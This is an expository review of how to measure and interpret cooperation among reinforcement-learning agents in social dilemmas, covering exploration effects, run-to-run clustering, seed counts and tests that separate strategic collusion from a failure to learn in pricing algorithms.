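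Julien Perolat and colleagues argued in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017) that no single number adequately describes a group with mixed incentives. They proposed measuring total reward, equality, sustainability and peace (the average number of agents not temporarily knocked out of the game). Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. In the public goods game, it is 1 when everyone gives half and 0.81 when the same two players give everything. When one player exploits the other in the prisoner's dilemma, it is 0.5, the lowest possible value for two players whose payoffs cannot be negative.

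### How exploration adds cooperation

An agent that always prefers defection but explores with probability ε still cooperates in ε/2 of rounds if it explores by picking either action at random, and in ε of rounds if it explores by taking the lower-ranked action. Exploration also keeps an agent that always prefers cooperation from cooperating in every round.

| ε | Random action: prefers defection / cooperation | Lower-ranked action: prefers defection / cooperation |
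|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5% / 99.5% | 1% / 99% |
| 0.1 | 5% / 95% | 10% / 90% |
| 0.5 | 25% / 75% | 50% / 50% |
| 1 | 50% / 50% | 100% / 0% |

With enough exploration, agents cooperate half the time whatever they have learned. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) shows this in simulations. As the baseline exploration rate rose, cooperation increased slightly, then fell markedly, then rose back towards 50 per cent as the rate approached 1. The last rise came from random choice, because agents could no longer consistently reinforce either action.

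Under the Boltzmann rule, the minimum also depends on the scale of the payoffs. If an agent estimates that defection is worth 1 point more than cooperation, it cooperates with probability 1/(1 + e^(1/temperature)), which is 27 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 12 per cent at 0.5. Multiplying every payoff by 10 makes the gap 10 points and reduces cooperation at a temperature of 1 to almost zero, although the game is strategically the same. Researchers also differ over what to count as the agent's learned policy. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* uses these probabilities, whereas many studies count only the action with the highest estimate, so that an agent that cooperates 27 per cent of the time is classed as a pure defector.

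A researcher can correct the measured cooperation rate of a memoryless agent for exploration. If the agent prefers cooperation in a share g of rounds and chooses at random with probability ε to explore, its measured rate is (1 − ε) × g + ε/2. With ε = 0.1, a measured rate of 14 per cent means that g is 10 per cent. The correction fails for agents with memory, because one exploratory defection can provoke further defections that are not exploratory. For example, two agents using win-stay lose-shift cooperate in about 86 per cent of rounds at ε = 0.1. The formula would correct this to 90 per cent, but without exploration they would settle at 100 per cent.

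Switching exploration off before measuring avoids the need to correct for it, but makes the measured cooperation rate depend more on the outcome the agents start from. Two tit-for-tat agents then cooperate in every round if they start from mutual cooperation, in no round if they start from mutual defection, and in half of all choices if they start from a one-sided defection. Starting them equally often from each of the four possible outcomes gives an average of 50 per cent.

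Measuring cooperation with exploration switched off shows whether exploration during training changed what the agents learned. In a further test with D = 0.25, Weng and Lee had their trained agents always take the higher-ranked action, and those that had explored more during training still cooperated less. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) finds that the amount of exploration can change how many stable outcomes exist and which starting policies lead to each.

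### Choosing when to measure

Agents that start with random actions cooperate about half the time before they have learned anything, so a rate of 50 per cent early in a run may reflect only those random actions.

A cooperation rate of 50 per cent can be temporary. In *Emergence of cooperation*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 Q-learners on a grid. Each agent's reward combined its own payoff with its neighbors' average payoff, which counted for more when the neighborhood had a good reputation. Cooperation stayed around 50 per cent for roughly 10,000 steps. It then rose quickly when the temptation to defect was low. When the temptation was closer to the critical level, cooperation fell almost to zero and recovered only after about 100,000 steps. A researcher could report half, almost no or high cooperation from this second case, depending on when they stopped the run.

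Slow change is harder to spot. If cooperation starts at 100 per cent and halves every million rounds, a researcher who runs the agents for a million rounds and plots the last 10,000 will see the rate fall from 50.3 to 50.0 per cent. If the rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across runs, the average of 20 runs has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the decline will look like a plateau.

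| Measurement | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| Average over the first million rounds | 72% |
| At round 500,000 | 71% |
| Last 10,000 of the first million rounds | 50% |
| At round 10 million | 0.1% |

The cooperation rate fell from 71 per cent at the midpoint of the run to 50 per cent at the end, so comparing the two would have revealed the decline. Doubling the length of the run is a more demanding check. Neither check is conclusive, because memoryless learners can take a long time to reach mutual defection.

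The same average curve can also hide sudden changes. Suppose every pair cooperates fully until it collapses into permanent defection, and half of the remaining cooperative pairs collapse in each million rounds. The average declines just as smoothly as before, but no pair ever has an intermediate rate. After a million rounds, these pairs are indistinguishable from split runs, although all of them will eventually defect. The even split in the well-mixed population described above might not last either, because its cooperators would eventually discover through exploration that defection earns a higher reward.

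### When runs fall into two clusters

Suppose five pairs cooperate in 98 per cent of rounds and five in 2 per cent. The mean is 50 per cent and the standard error is 16 points, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 14 to 86 per cent, and every pair's rate falls outside it. With 50 pairs of each kind, the interval narrows to 40 to 60 per cent. Adding pairs makes the estimate of the mean more precise, but no pair cooperates at close to that rate.

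Clusters like these occur in Zhao and colleagues' simulations, where some runs near the critical temptation ended in full defection and others at about 80 per cent cooperation, with the same settings but different random starting conditions. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2024) traces a similar split to the agents' initial estimates. In one version of its game, agents always reached mutual cooperation when the dilemma was weak and mutual defection when it was strong. At intermediate strengths, they could reach either outcome, depending on those estimates.

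Pooling results from different settings can also create clusters. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that populations of gradient learners ended in unconditional defection if all agents learned at the same rate, but in a generous form of tit-for-tat if their learning rates varied. A cooperation rate averaged over both kinds of population would not describe the behaviour of either.

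The same problem occurs outside social dilemmas. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 1,000 deep Q-learners on a task in which a car must climb a hill. The average score was about −425, but most agents scored around −450 and a minority around −250. Patterson and colleagues distinguish a confidence interval, which shows how precise the estimate of the mean is, from a tolerance interval, which covers a stated share of individual runs. For the ten pairs above, a tolerance interval would show that cooperation ranges from very low to very high, but not that the middle is empty, so a plot of every run is still necessary.

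With few runs, a researcher may see only one cluster and conclude that the results hardly vary:

| Number of runs | Two equal clusters: chance of seeing only one | One cluster holds 5% of runs: chance of missing it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 86% |
| 5 | 6% | 77% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 60% |
| 30 | Almost zero | 21% |

*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that with about three random seeds, researchers will most likely report the average of the high-scoring cluster and overlook the method's instability. (A seed is the number that sets a program's random choices, so each seed gives a different run.)

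### How many runs are enough?

Recommendations for the number of seeds differ because they serve different purposes. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, ran 20 seeds in each of its eight environments. On average, the uncertainty interval shrank from about 90 per cent with two seeds to 40 with three and 22 with five, so the paper sees little benefit beyond five on most tasks. It still reports results for ten, and warns that a small number of seeds can understate the variance. In one of Patterson and colleagues' examples, where about 5 per cent of runs did very badly, they needed about 20 runs to represent the variation and 30 to estimate the mean accurately. Representing the variation is more relevant to social dilemmas, because researchers want to know whether a minority of runs ends differently, which a narrow interval around the mean does not show.

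Five runs can also be too few to compare two methods. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites an analysis of Atari games by Agarwal and colleagues, in which comparing averages from five runs per game produced false positives more than half the time.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results and averages the rest. This reduces the influence of unusual runs, but in a social dilemma those runs may be an important result. If 16 of 20 pairs cooperate 98 per cent of the time and the other four 2 per cent of the time, the ordinary mean is 79 per cent and the interquartile mean is 98 per cent. The interquartile mean does not show that a fifth of the pairs learned to defect. Patterson and colleagues raise the same objection about agents that fail catastrophically.

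Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL*, reviewed 75 papers on agents that share a common reward. A third of the papers gave no proper measure of uncertainty. They propose doing ten independent training runs, testing for 32 episodes after every 10,000 training steps, reporting 95 per cent confidence intervals and publishing the raw data. Test episodes cannot replace training runs, because 32 episodes with one trained pair show how that pair plays, not how often learning produces such a pair. Similarly, 10,000 agents that interact on one grid count as one run.

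Gorsane and colleagues limit their protocol to cooperative settings, and one part of it would be misleading in a social dilemma. The protocol measures final performance using the best joint policy found at any time during training. This is a reasonable way to choose a policy when all agents share a reward. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would select the policy that earned the pair the most, which could come from a temporary period of cooperation before both agents learned to defect.

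### What a report should show

Researchers already have most of the information they need to identify the process behind a middling rate, because their simulations generate it. They need to keep it separate for each run:

| Information to report | What it helps to distinguish |
|---|---|
| Share of rounds with each joint outcome or, in groups, with each number of contributors | Coin flips, cycling and turn-taking |
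| Cooperation rate of every run, as a plot or table | Split runs and cycling |
| Payoff of each agent in each run | Turn-taking and exploitation; equal contributions and fixed roles |
| Cooperation over time in individual runs, with the total length and the rounds measured | Lasting cooperation, slow decline and sudden collapse |
| Exploration rule and rate during training and measurement, with a result for exploration switched off | Learned and random cooperation |

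*Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (2026) follows several of these practices. It lists results seed by seed and tests agents after switching learning off. For each point on a 15-by-15 grid of learning rates, it gives the fraction of seeds, usually out of ten, in which a moving pattern appeared. A study of the prisoner's dilemma could similarly report, for example, that 14 of 30 pairs ended in mutual cooperation, 13 in mutual defection and three in cycles.

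## How can strategic cooperation be told from a failure to learn?

When two agents end a run in mutual cooperation, they may cooperate because a defector would lose its partner's cooperation, or because they never learned that defecting earns more. Their recorded choices look the same in both cases.

Economists have studied this problem most closely in pricing algorithms, where charging a high price counts as cooperation and undercutting a rival as defection. The most direct test is to work out whether an agent could earn more by changing its behavior while its partner keeps its learned strategy. Other tests are simpler to run, but their results are easier to misinterpret.

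### Genuine and spurious collusion

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let two Q-learning firms choose among 15 prices. Each firm remembered both prices from the previous round and had a discount factor of 0.95. Exploration started at 100 per cent and gradually fell towards zero. The researchers ran 1,000 pairs, and nearly every run continued until neither firm's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. In the main experiment, the firms ended up earning 85 per cent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought them over competition.

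The researchers then froze the strategies and made one firm undercut its rival for one round. The rival cut its own price in response, for example from 1.78 to about 1.54, and in most cases both prices returned to their old levels within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, undercutting lowered the firm's total discounted profit, typically by 3 to 4 per cent. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the firms had learned to punish defection.

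Xavier Lambin and his co-authors dispute that high prices and apparent punishment show that algorithms have learned to collude. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found seemingly collusive behavior in simulated battery operations and showed that it could come from imperfect exploration. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, observed that price wars follow price increases as well as price cuts, although an increase does not harm the firm's rival. Some algorithms settled on outcomes worse than competition and punished deviations from them. In *Less than meets the eye* (2024), Lambin argues that the high prices and the apparent punishment both arise from simultaneous experiments and slow learning, and that neither causes the other.

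Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call collusion genuine if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and spurious if the algorithms are missing a chance to earn more. In reply to an earlier version of Epivent and Lambin's paper, they argued that punishing price rises is compatible with genuine collusion, because grim trigger does it too. But they are puzzled that agents learning by trial and error would acquire this behaviour.

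Their main evidence is an experiment that compared two ways of exploring, in a market where the cost is 1 and the monopoly price is 2. Some agents explored at random, at a rate that fell towards zero. Others started with estimates far above anything they could earn, so each price they tried earned less than estimated and they moved on to another. Without memory, the random explorers almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while the optimistic agents ended at much higher prices. The same contrast appeared when agents had memory but a discount factor close to zero. Patient random explorers with memory earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profits, and they punished an agent that was forced to undercut.

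Optimistic initial estimates, which Calvano and colleagues conclude seem to be responsible for spurious collusion, are not its only cause. Compte's fast-learning memoryless agents sometimes cooperated despite starting with a slight preference for defection. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists several conditions for spurious collusion from earlier work, including little exploration and updating only the chosen action. Still, Calvano and colleagues' experiment shows that the high prices set by agents that explored at random depended on memory and patience, as genuine collusion should.

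The dispute is partly due to the two sides asking different questions. Calvano and colleagues ask whether an agent would lose by defecting now, whereas Lambin also asks how the agents came to cooperate. A pair could start cooperating by coincidence and continue because each agent has learned to retaliate. The tests below mostly address the first question.

Authors also differ in how they use "collusion". *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) applies it to any price above the competitive level, but *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning firms can lock in high prices and calls the result spurious.

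### Forcing one defection

To test whether cooperation is strategic, a researcher can switch off learning and exploration, wait for play to settle, and make one agent defect once. The agent then returns to its learned strategy. If the partner retaliates and the defector's total discounted payoff falls, the agent had no incentive to defect in that particular way.

Learning has to be off because ongoing updates can look like punishment. In the earlier example of spontaneous coupling, Alice tried defection, both agents defected in the next round, and then both cooperated again. Alice lost by defecting, earning 3.8 + 2 = 5.8 over two rounds instead of 7.2. Yet neither agent could remember what the other had done. If a researcher had frozen their estimates first, Bob would not have responded. Calvano and colleagues froze the strategies, so ongoing learning cannot explain the price cuts they observed.

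Even with learning switched off, a pair can pass the test when one agent is open to exploitation. The discussion paper *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2022) reduced the pricing game to two prices, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma with T = 0.3679, R = 0.3375, P = 0.2229 and S = 0.1180. Suppose player A defects only after exploiting player B, and B defects only after being exploited. B could then exploit A without being punished. But if the researcher forces A to defect, both players defect in the next round and then return to cooperation. The deviation lowers A's discounted payoff whenever the discount factor is above 0.27, so B appears to have deterred A from defecting.

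But A never retaliates. If the researcher forces B to defect instead, A goes on cooperating, so B could defect forever and earn 0.3679 per round, 9 per cent more than it gets from cooperating. A researcher therefore has to force each agent to defect in turn and count the results pair by pair. Den Boer and colleagues also object that an average response over 1,000 pairs may not describe most of them, and they recommend testing permanent price changes as well as single cuts.

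A further control, based on Epivent and Lambin's price rises, is to test whether agents react to a harmless change as strongly as to a harmful one. If they do, their reaction may be a general way of returning to familiar play. A researcher could run this test in a public goods game by forcing an agent to contribute more than usual, but the prisoner's dilemma has no action more generous than cooperation. Calvano and colleagues' 2020 results include evidence for and against this explanation. After small price cuts, both firms cut further, which is hard to explain as a mechanical return to the old price. But the firms responded in much the same way whether one or both had deviated.

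### Finding the best reply to a frozen agent

A best-response test searches for the most profitable alternative strategy, whereas a forced defection tries only one. The researcher freezes one agent, then either calculates the strategy that earns the most against it or trains a new agent to find that strategy. If this strategy earns more than the frozen agent's original partner did, the partner was not playing a best response.

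Take an agent that cooperates only after mutual defection, in a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Now freeze one of them and find the best reply, starting after a round of mutual defection:

| Round | Frozen agent | A copy of the agent earns | The best reply earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | 3 | 5 |
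| 2 | Defects | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Cooperates | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | Defects | 1 | 1 |

The best reply to the frozen agent is to defect in every round. The frozen agent will defect in round 2 whether its partner cooperated or defected in round 1, so defecting in round 1 brings no extra punishment. Cooperating in round 2 would earn 0 instead of 1 and delay the next round in which the frozen agent cooperates.

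The average payoff rises from 2 to 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total value rises from (3 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.81) = 20.5 to (5 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.81) = 31.1, a gain of 51 per cent. Neither agent in the original pair had any incentive to cooperate, so their cooperation rate of 50 per cent came from a failure to learn.

The size of the gain can be misleading. Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners often used this same strategy in their game with T = 50 and R = 48. At a discount factor of 0.95, the best reply earns only 2.8 per cent more than the strategy itself. A researcher who ignored losses below 5 per cent would pass the pair in this game and fail it in the previous one, although the agents make the same mistake. In both games, the best reply gains T − R each time the frozen agent cooperates, so it helps to report the missed gain relative to T − R.

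Calvano and colleagues calculated exact best replies for their pricing agents. In about half the sessions of their main experiment, both firms played a best reply along the path they followed, and the average loss from falling short of a best reply was only 0.2 per cent of total value. But at a discount factor of 0.95, total value equals 20 rounds of profit, so a 0.2 per cent loss is 4 per cent of one round's profit. Across all possible states, the average loss was 1.8 per cent, and the firms very rarely played a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

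With only two prices, den Boer and colleagues could compare each final pair of strategies with a complete list of equilibria. About 41 per cent of runs ended in win-stay lose-shift, 2.4 per cent in grim trigger and 3.6 per cent in always defect. The other 53 per cent ended in pairs that were not equilibria. Yet both firms charged the high price in about 75 per cent of rounds. Win-stay lose-shift and grim trigger, the two cooperative equilibria, can account for at most 43 percentage points of that, so more than 30 points came from pairs in which at least one firm could have done better by changing its strategy. Den Boer and colleagues accept that this does not prove the same is true with 15 prices.

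For a neural network, researchers usually have to approximate the best reply by training a new agent against it, as Piche and colleagues did with language models. The new agent may miss a weakness, so its gain is only a lower bound on what the best reply could gain. Training several new agents and trying simple strategies such as always defect reduces the risk of missing one. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov report a related result in *Collusion by mistake*, where some more sophisticated algorithms exploited the seemingly collusive ones in simulations.

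If an agent cooperates and even an exact best reply to its partner's strategy would earn it no more reward, that strategy must reduce the agent's later reward when it defects, because defecting always earns more within a single round. This is strong evidence that the agent has an incentive to cooperate. However, two agents that always defect also can't gain by changing strategy alone, so the result means little without their cooperation rate.

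### Taking away memory or the future

A researcher can also retrain the agents without memory or with a discount factor of zero. Theory allows only defection in either case, so any cooperation that remains, apart from exploration, must be a failure to learn.

In their 2020 study, Calvano and colleagues tested firms without memory and firms that gave less weight to future profits. The memoryless firms earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95 to 0.35 cut the firms' share of the possible profit above the competitive level from 85 to 16 per cent. Rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available price would by itself give almost 12 per cent. Below 0.35, however, profits rose slightly again, although in theory the firms have even less reason to collude.

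The researchers suspect that the discount factor, γ, affected how fast the firms learned. Once a firm's estimates have settled, the newest payoff has a relative weight of α × (1 − γ) in an update, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.15, this weight is 0.15 at γ = 0, 20 times the 0.0075 at γ = 0.95. A fairer test would adjust the learning rate along with the discount factor, or repeat the experiment at several learning rates.

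Removing memory also makes the learning problem much smaller. A firm that remembers two prices has 225 states and must learn 3,375 estimates, while a memoryless firm must learn only 15. Learning to compete with 15 estimates does not show that the firm would have learned equally well with 3,375. Setting the discount factor near zero while keeping memory avoids this objection, so the two tests in Calvano and colleagues' 2023 paper are more convincing together than either is alone.

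A memoryless agent must have no record of its own past actions or its partner's. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) shows that algorithms can learn "self-punishment", a reward-punishment scheme that does not depend on the rival's actions.

These tests are most informative when cooperation survives. If cooperation disappears, it may have been strategic, but the result isn't conclusive, because a lower discount factor also reduced cooperation among Xu and Zhao's memoryless learners.

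### Training for longer

If agents cooperate only because they have not yet learned to defect, more training should reduce their cooperation. The extra training must include exploration, since agents that never try defection learn nothing new about it.

Den Boer and colleagues varied how quickly exploration faded in their two-price game, using an exploration rate of e^(−βt) in round t. The table shows when win-stay lose-shift first became an equilibrium and how many runs ended in that strategy or grim trigger.

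| β | Win-stay lose-shift possible from round | Runs ending in a retaliatory equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 123 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 1,231 | 16% |
| 0.0001 | 12,309 | 46% |
| 0.00001 | 123,086 | 54% |
| 0.000001 | 1,230,860 | 55% |

More exploration produced more strategic cooperation at first, but a hundredfold increase from β = 0.0001 raised it by only 9 percentage points. About 45 per cent of runs still ended in defection or no equilibrium.

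Retaliation is worth learning only once the partner behaves predictably. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains that the best reply to a rival that sets prices at random cannot be collusive, because such a rival does not punish. In den Boer and colleagues' game, the exploration rate had to fall below 29 per cent before win-stay lose-shift could be an equilibrium. A researcher who keeps exploration high throughout a long run may therefore remove both genuine and spurious cooperation.

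With more exploration, the most patient Q-learners in Kasberger and colleagues' study cooperated more in the games where win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium and less in the one where it is not. But at a slightly lower discount factor, more exploration also reduced cooperation in a game where win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium. A fall in cooperation therefore doesn't prove that the earlier cooperation was a mistake. Even memoryless learners can keep cooperating throughout a long run, so stable cooperation is not necessarily strategic.

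### Reading and estimating strategies

Researchers can read a Q-learner's strategy directly from its table of estimates. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) does this in a simplified market and finds that the most successful algorithms learn win-stay lose-shift. This becomes harder as the table grows. In Calvano and colleagues' 2020 study, a strategy assigned one of 15 prices to each of 225 states. The strategies varied so much between sessions that their average was almost flat, with no clear pattern.

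Researchers estimate the strategies of people and neural networks from play. The simplest method is to measure how often an agent cooperates after each of the four joint outcomes. But a pair that has cooperated for 1,000 rounds provides data only on what each agent does after mutual cooperation. Always cooperate, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay lose-shift would all have produced the same record, although a partner could exploit the first without being punished. Researchers can get the missing data by turning off the agent's learning, presenting it with each of the four outcomes and recording its choice. An agent that remembers two rounds has 16 possible histories to test.

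Researchers can also estimate a mixture of known strategies, as Kasberger and colleagues did for people, but the result depends on which strategies are on their list. Suppose the data come from agents that cooperate only after mutual defection, but the list contains only the four standard strategies. Since these agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, the strategies would predict their choices as follows:

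| Strategy on the list | After mutual cooperation | After mutual defection | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual choice | Defect | Cooperate | – |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 50% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Cooperate | Cooperate | 50% |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | Defect | 0% |
| Grim trigger | Cooperate | Defect | 0% |

The estimate could therefore describe the population as a mixture of defectors and win-stay lose-shift players who make many mistakes, even though neither is present. A high estimated error rate may mean the list is missing a strategy.

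Researchers can also pair agents from different runs. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which collusion broke down when trained policies moved from the training environment to the market. Such a breakdown shows that the learned behavior does not transfer, but it does not show that the behavior was a mistake. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, pairs of agents coordinated on different prices in different sessions, so a strategy that effectively rewards and punishes its original partner may treat a new partner's usual price as a deviation.

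### Checking whether cooperation follows the incentives

Strategic cooperation should vary with the payoffs, the discount factor and group size. But a change in the predicted direction is weak evidence of strategy, since memoryless learners also respond to the payoffs.

Agents are less likely to match a prediction by accident when it specifies where cooperation begins, as Li and colleagues' turn-taking formula does. In Calvano and colleagues' pricing game, grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price only if the discount factor is at least about 0.40. Profits fell smoothly as the discount factor declined, and the drop began at discount factors well above that threshold. The direction fits the theory, but the threshold does not explain the pattern.

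Changing the size of the group can also change how well agents learn. Calvano and colleagues found that firms captured 85 per cent of the possible extra profit when there were two of them, 64 per cent with three and 56 per cent with four, which is consistent with the theory of collusion. But each firm's table also grew, from 3,375 estimates with two firms to about 50,000 with three and more than 750,000 with four, while the amount of exploration stayed the same. With more exploration and a lower learning rate, three firms captured nearly 75 per cent. About half of the drop between two and three firms therefore came from the learning settings.

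Researchers can also shift every payoff by the same amount, which leaves the incentives unchanged but can change how a Q-learner explores. Suppose its initial estimates are zero and the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0. Subtracting 6 from each payoff makes them all negative, so the initial estimates are now too high, which encourages the agent to try both actions. If the agent then cooperates more or less often, the incentives cannot explain the difference.

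### Would a designer choose the same algorithm?

All the tests on frozen agents take the partner's finished strategy as given. But an agent's designer chooses its algorithm before learning begins, and a different algorithm could change what the partner learns. Two agents may therefore end up playing best replies to each other even though one designer would have earned more by submitting another algorithm.

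Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz addressed this problem in the early 2000s with the learning equilibrium. They treat each learning algorithm as a strategy in a larger game. The algorithms are in equilibrium if no player can gain by switching to a different one while the others keep theirs. Because the players do not know the payoffs at the start, this must hold for every game in a given class. In an efficient learning equilibrium, the algorithms must also reach good payoffs, and make switching unprofitable, within a reasonable time.

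Den Boer and colleagues compared Q-learning with Exp3, a standard algorithm without memory that chooses prices with better estimated past results more often. They used the 15-price market with a discount factor of 0.9999. The table shows the firm's profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 1 is the monopoly profit.

| Firm's algorithm | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
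| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

A firm earns more with Exp3 than with Q-learning whichever algorithm its rival uses, but both firms would earn more if both used Q-learning than if both used Exp3. The choice of algorithm is therefore a prisoner's dilemma in which Q-learning is the dominated action.

The comparison is weaker evidence about trained Q-learners. It covers about 84,500 rounds, and with the exploration settings used, the Q-learner still chose at random more than 70 per cent of the time at the end. Exp3 was competing with an agent that had hardly begun to use what it had learned. Slow learning still matters to a designer, though. At a discount factor of 0.95, the first 165 rounds account for at least 99.9 per cent of total discounted profit, so collusion that appears after hundreds of thousands of rounds adds almost nothing to that total.

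Designers can also keep the same algorithm and change its settings. In *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) let two designers each choose a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learner. Ten values for each setting gave 1,000 possible agents and a million pairs. The researchers simulated every pair 40 times in a market with seven prices and averaged profit over all 40,000 rounds, so profit lost to exploration lowered the average.

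In the one equilibrium found, both designers chose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. The resulting prices varied a great deal but were only slightly above the competitive level on average. The two firms' combined profits were highest when their agents differed. One agent learned fast, explored often and gave more weight to future profit, while the other learned slowly, explored little and put most weight on immediate profit. The slow learner earned more, so the other agent's designer had reason to choose different settings.

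Carissimo and colleagues conclude that strong collusion requires someone to coordinate the agents' settings, which they call orchestration. Their argument also applies to simulated social dilemmas, where researchers usually give all agents identical settings. Cooperation between such agents shows what one designer can achieve by controlling both sides, but two designers with separate interests might not choose those settings.

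The result depends on which options the designers have and which profits are counted. Exploration rates were fixed in all of the million pairs, so the simulations do not directly test Carissimo and colleagues' claim that a designer would never choose an exploration rate that falls over time. A designer who could train an agent before releasing it would lose less profit to exploration during play, and so might prefer different settings.
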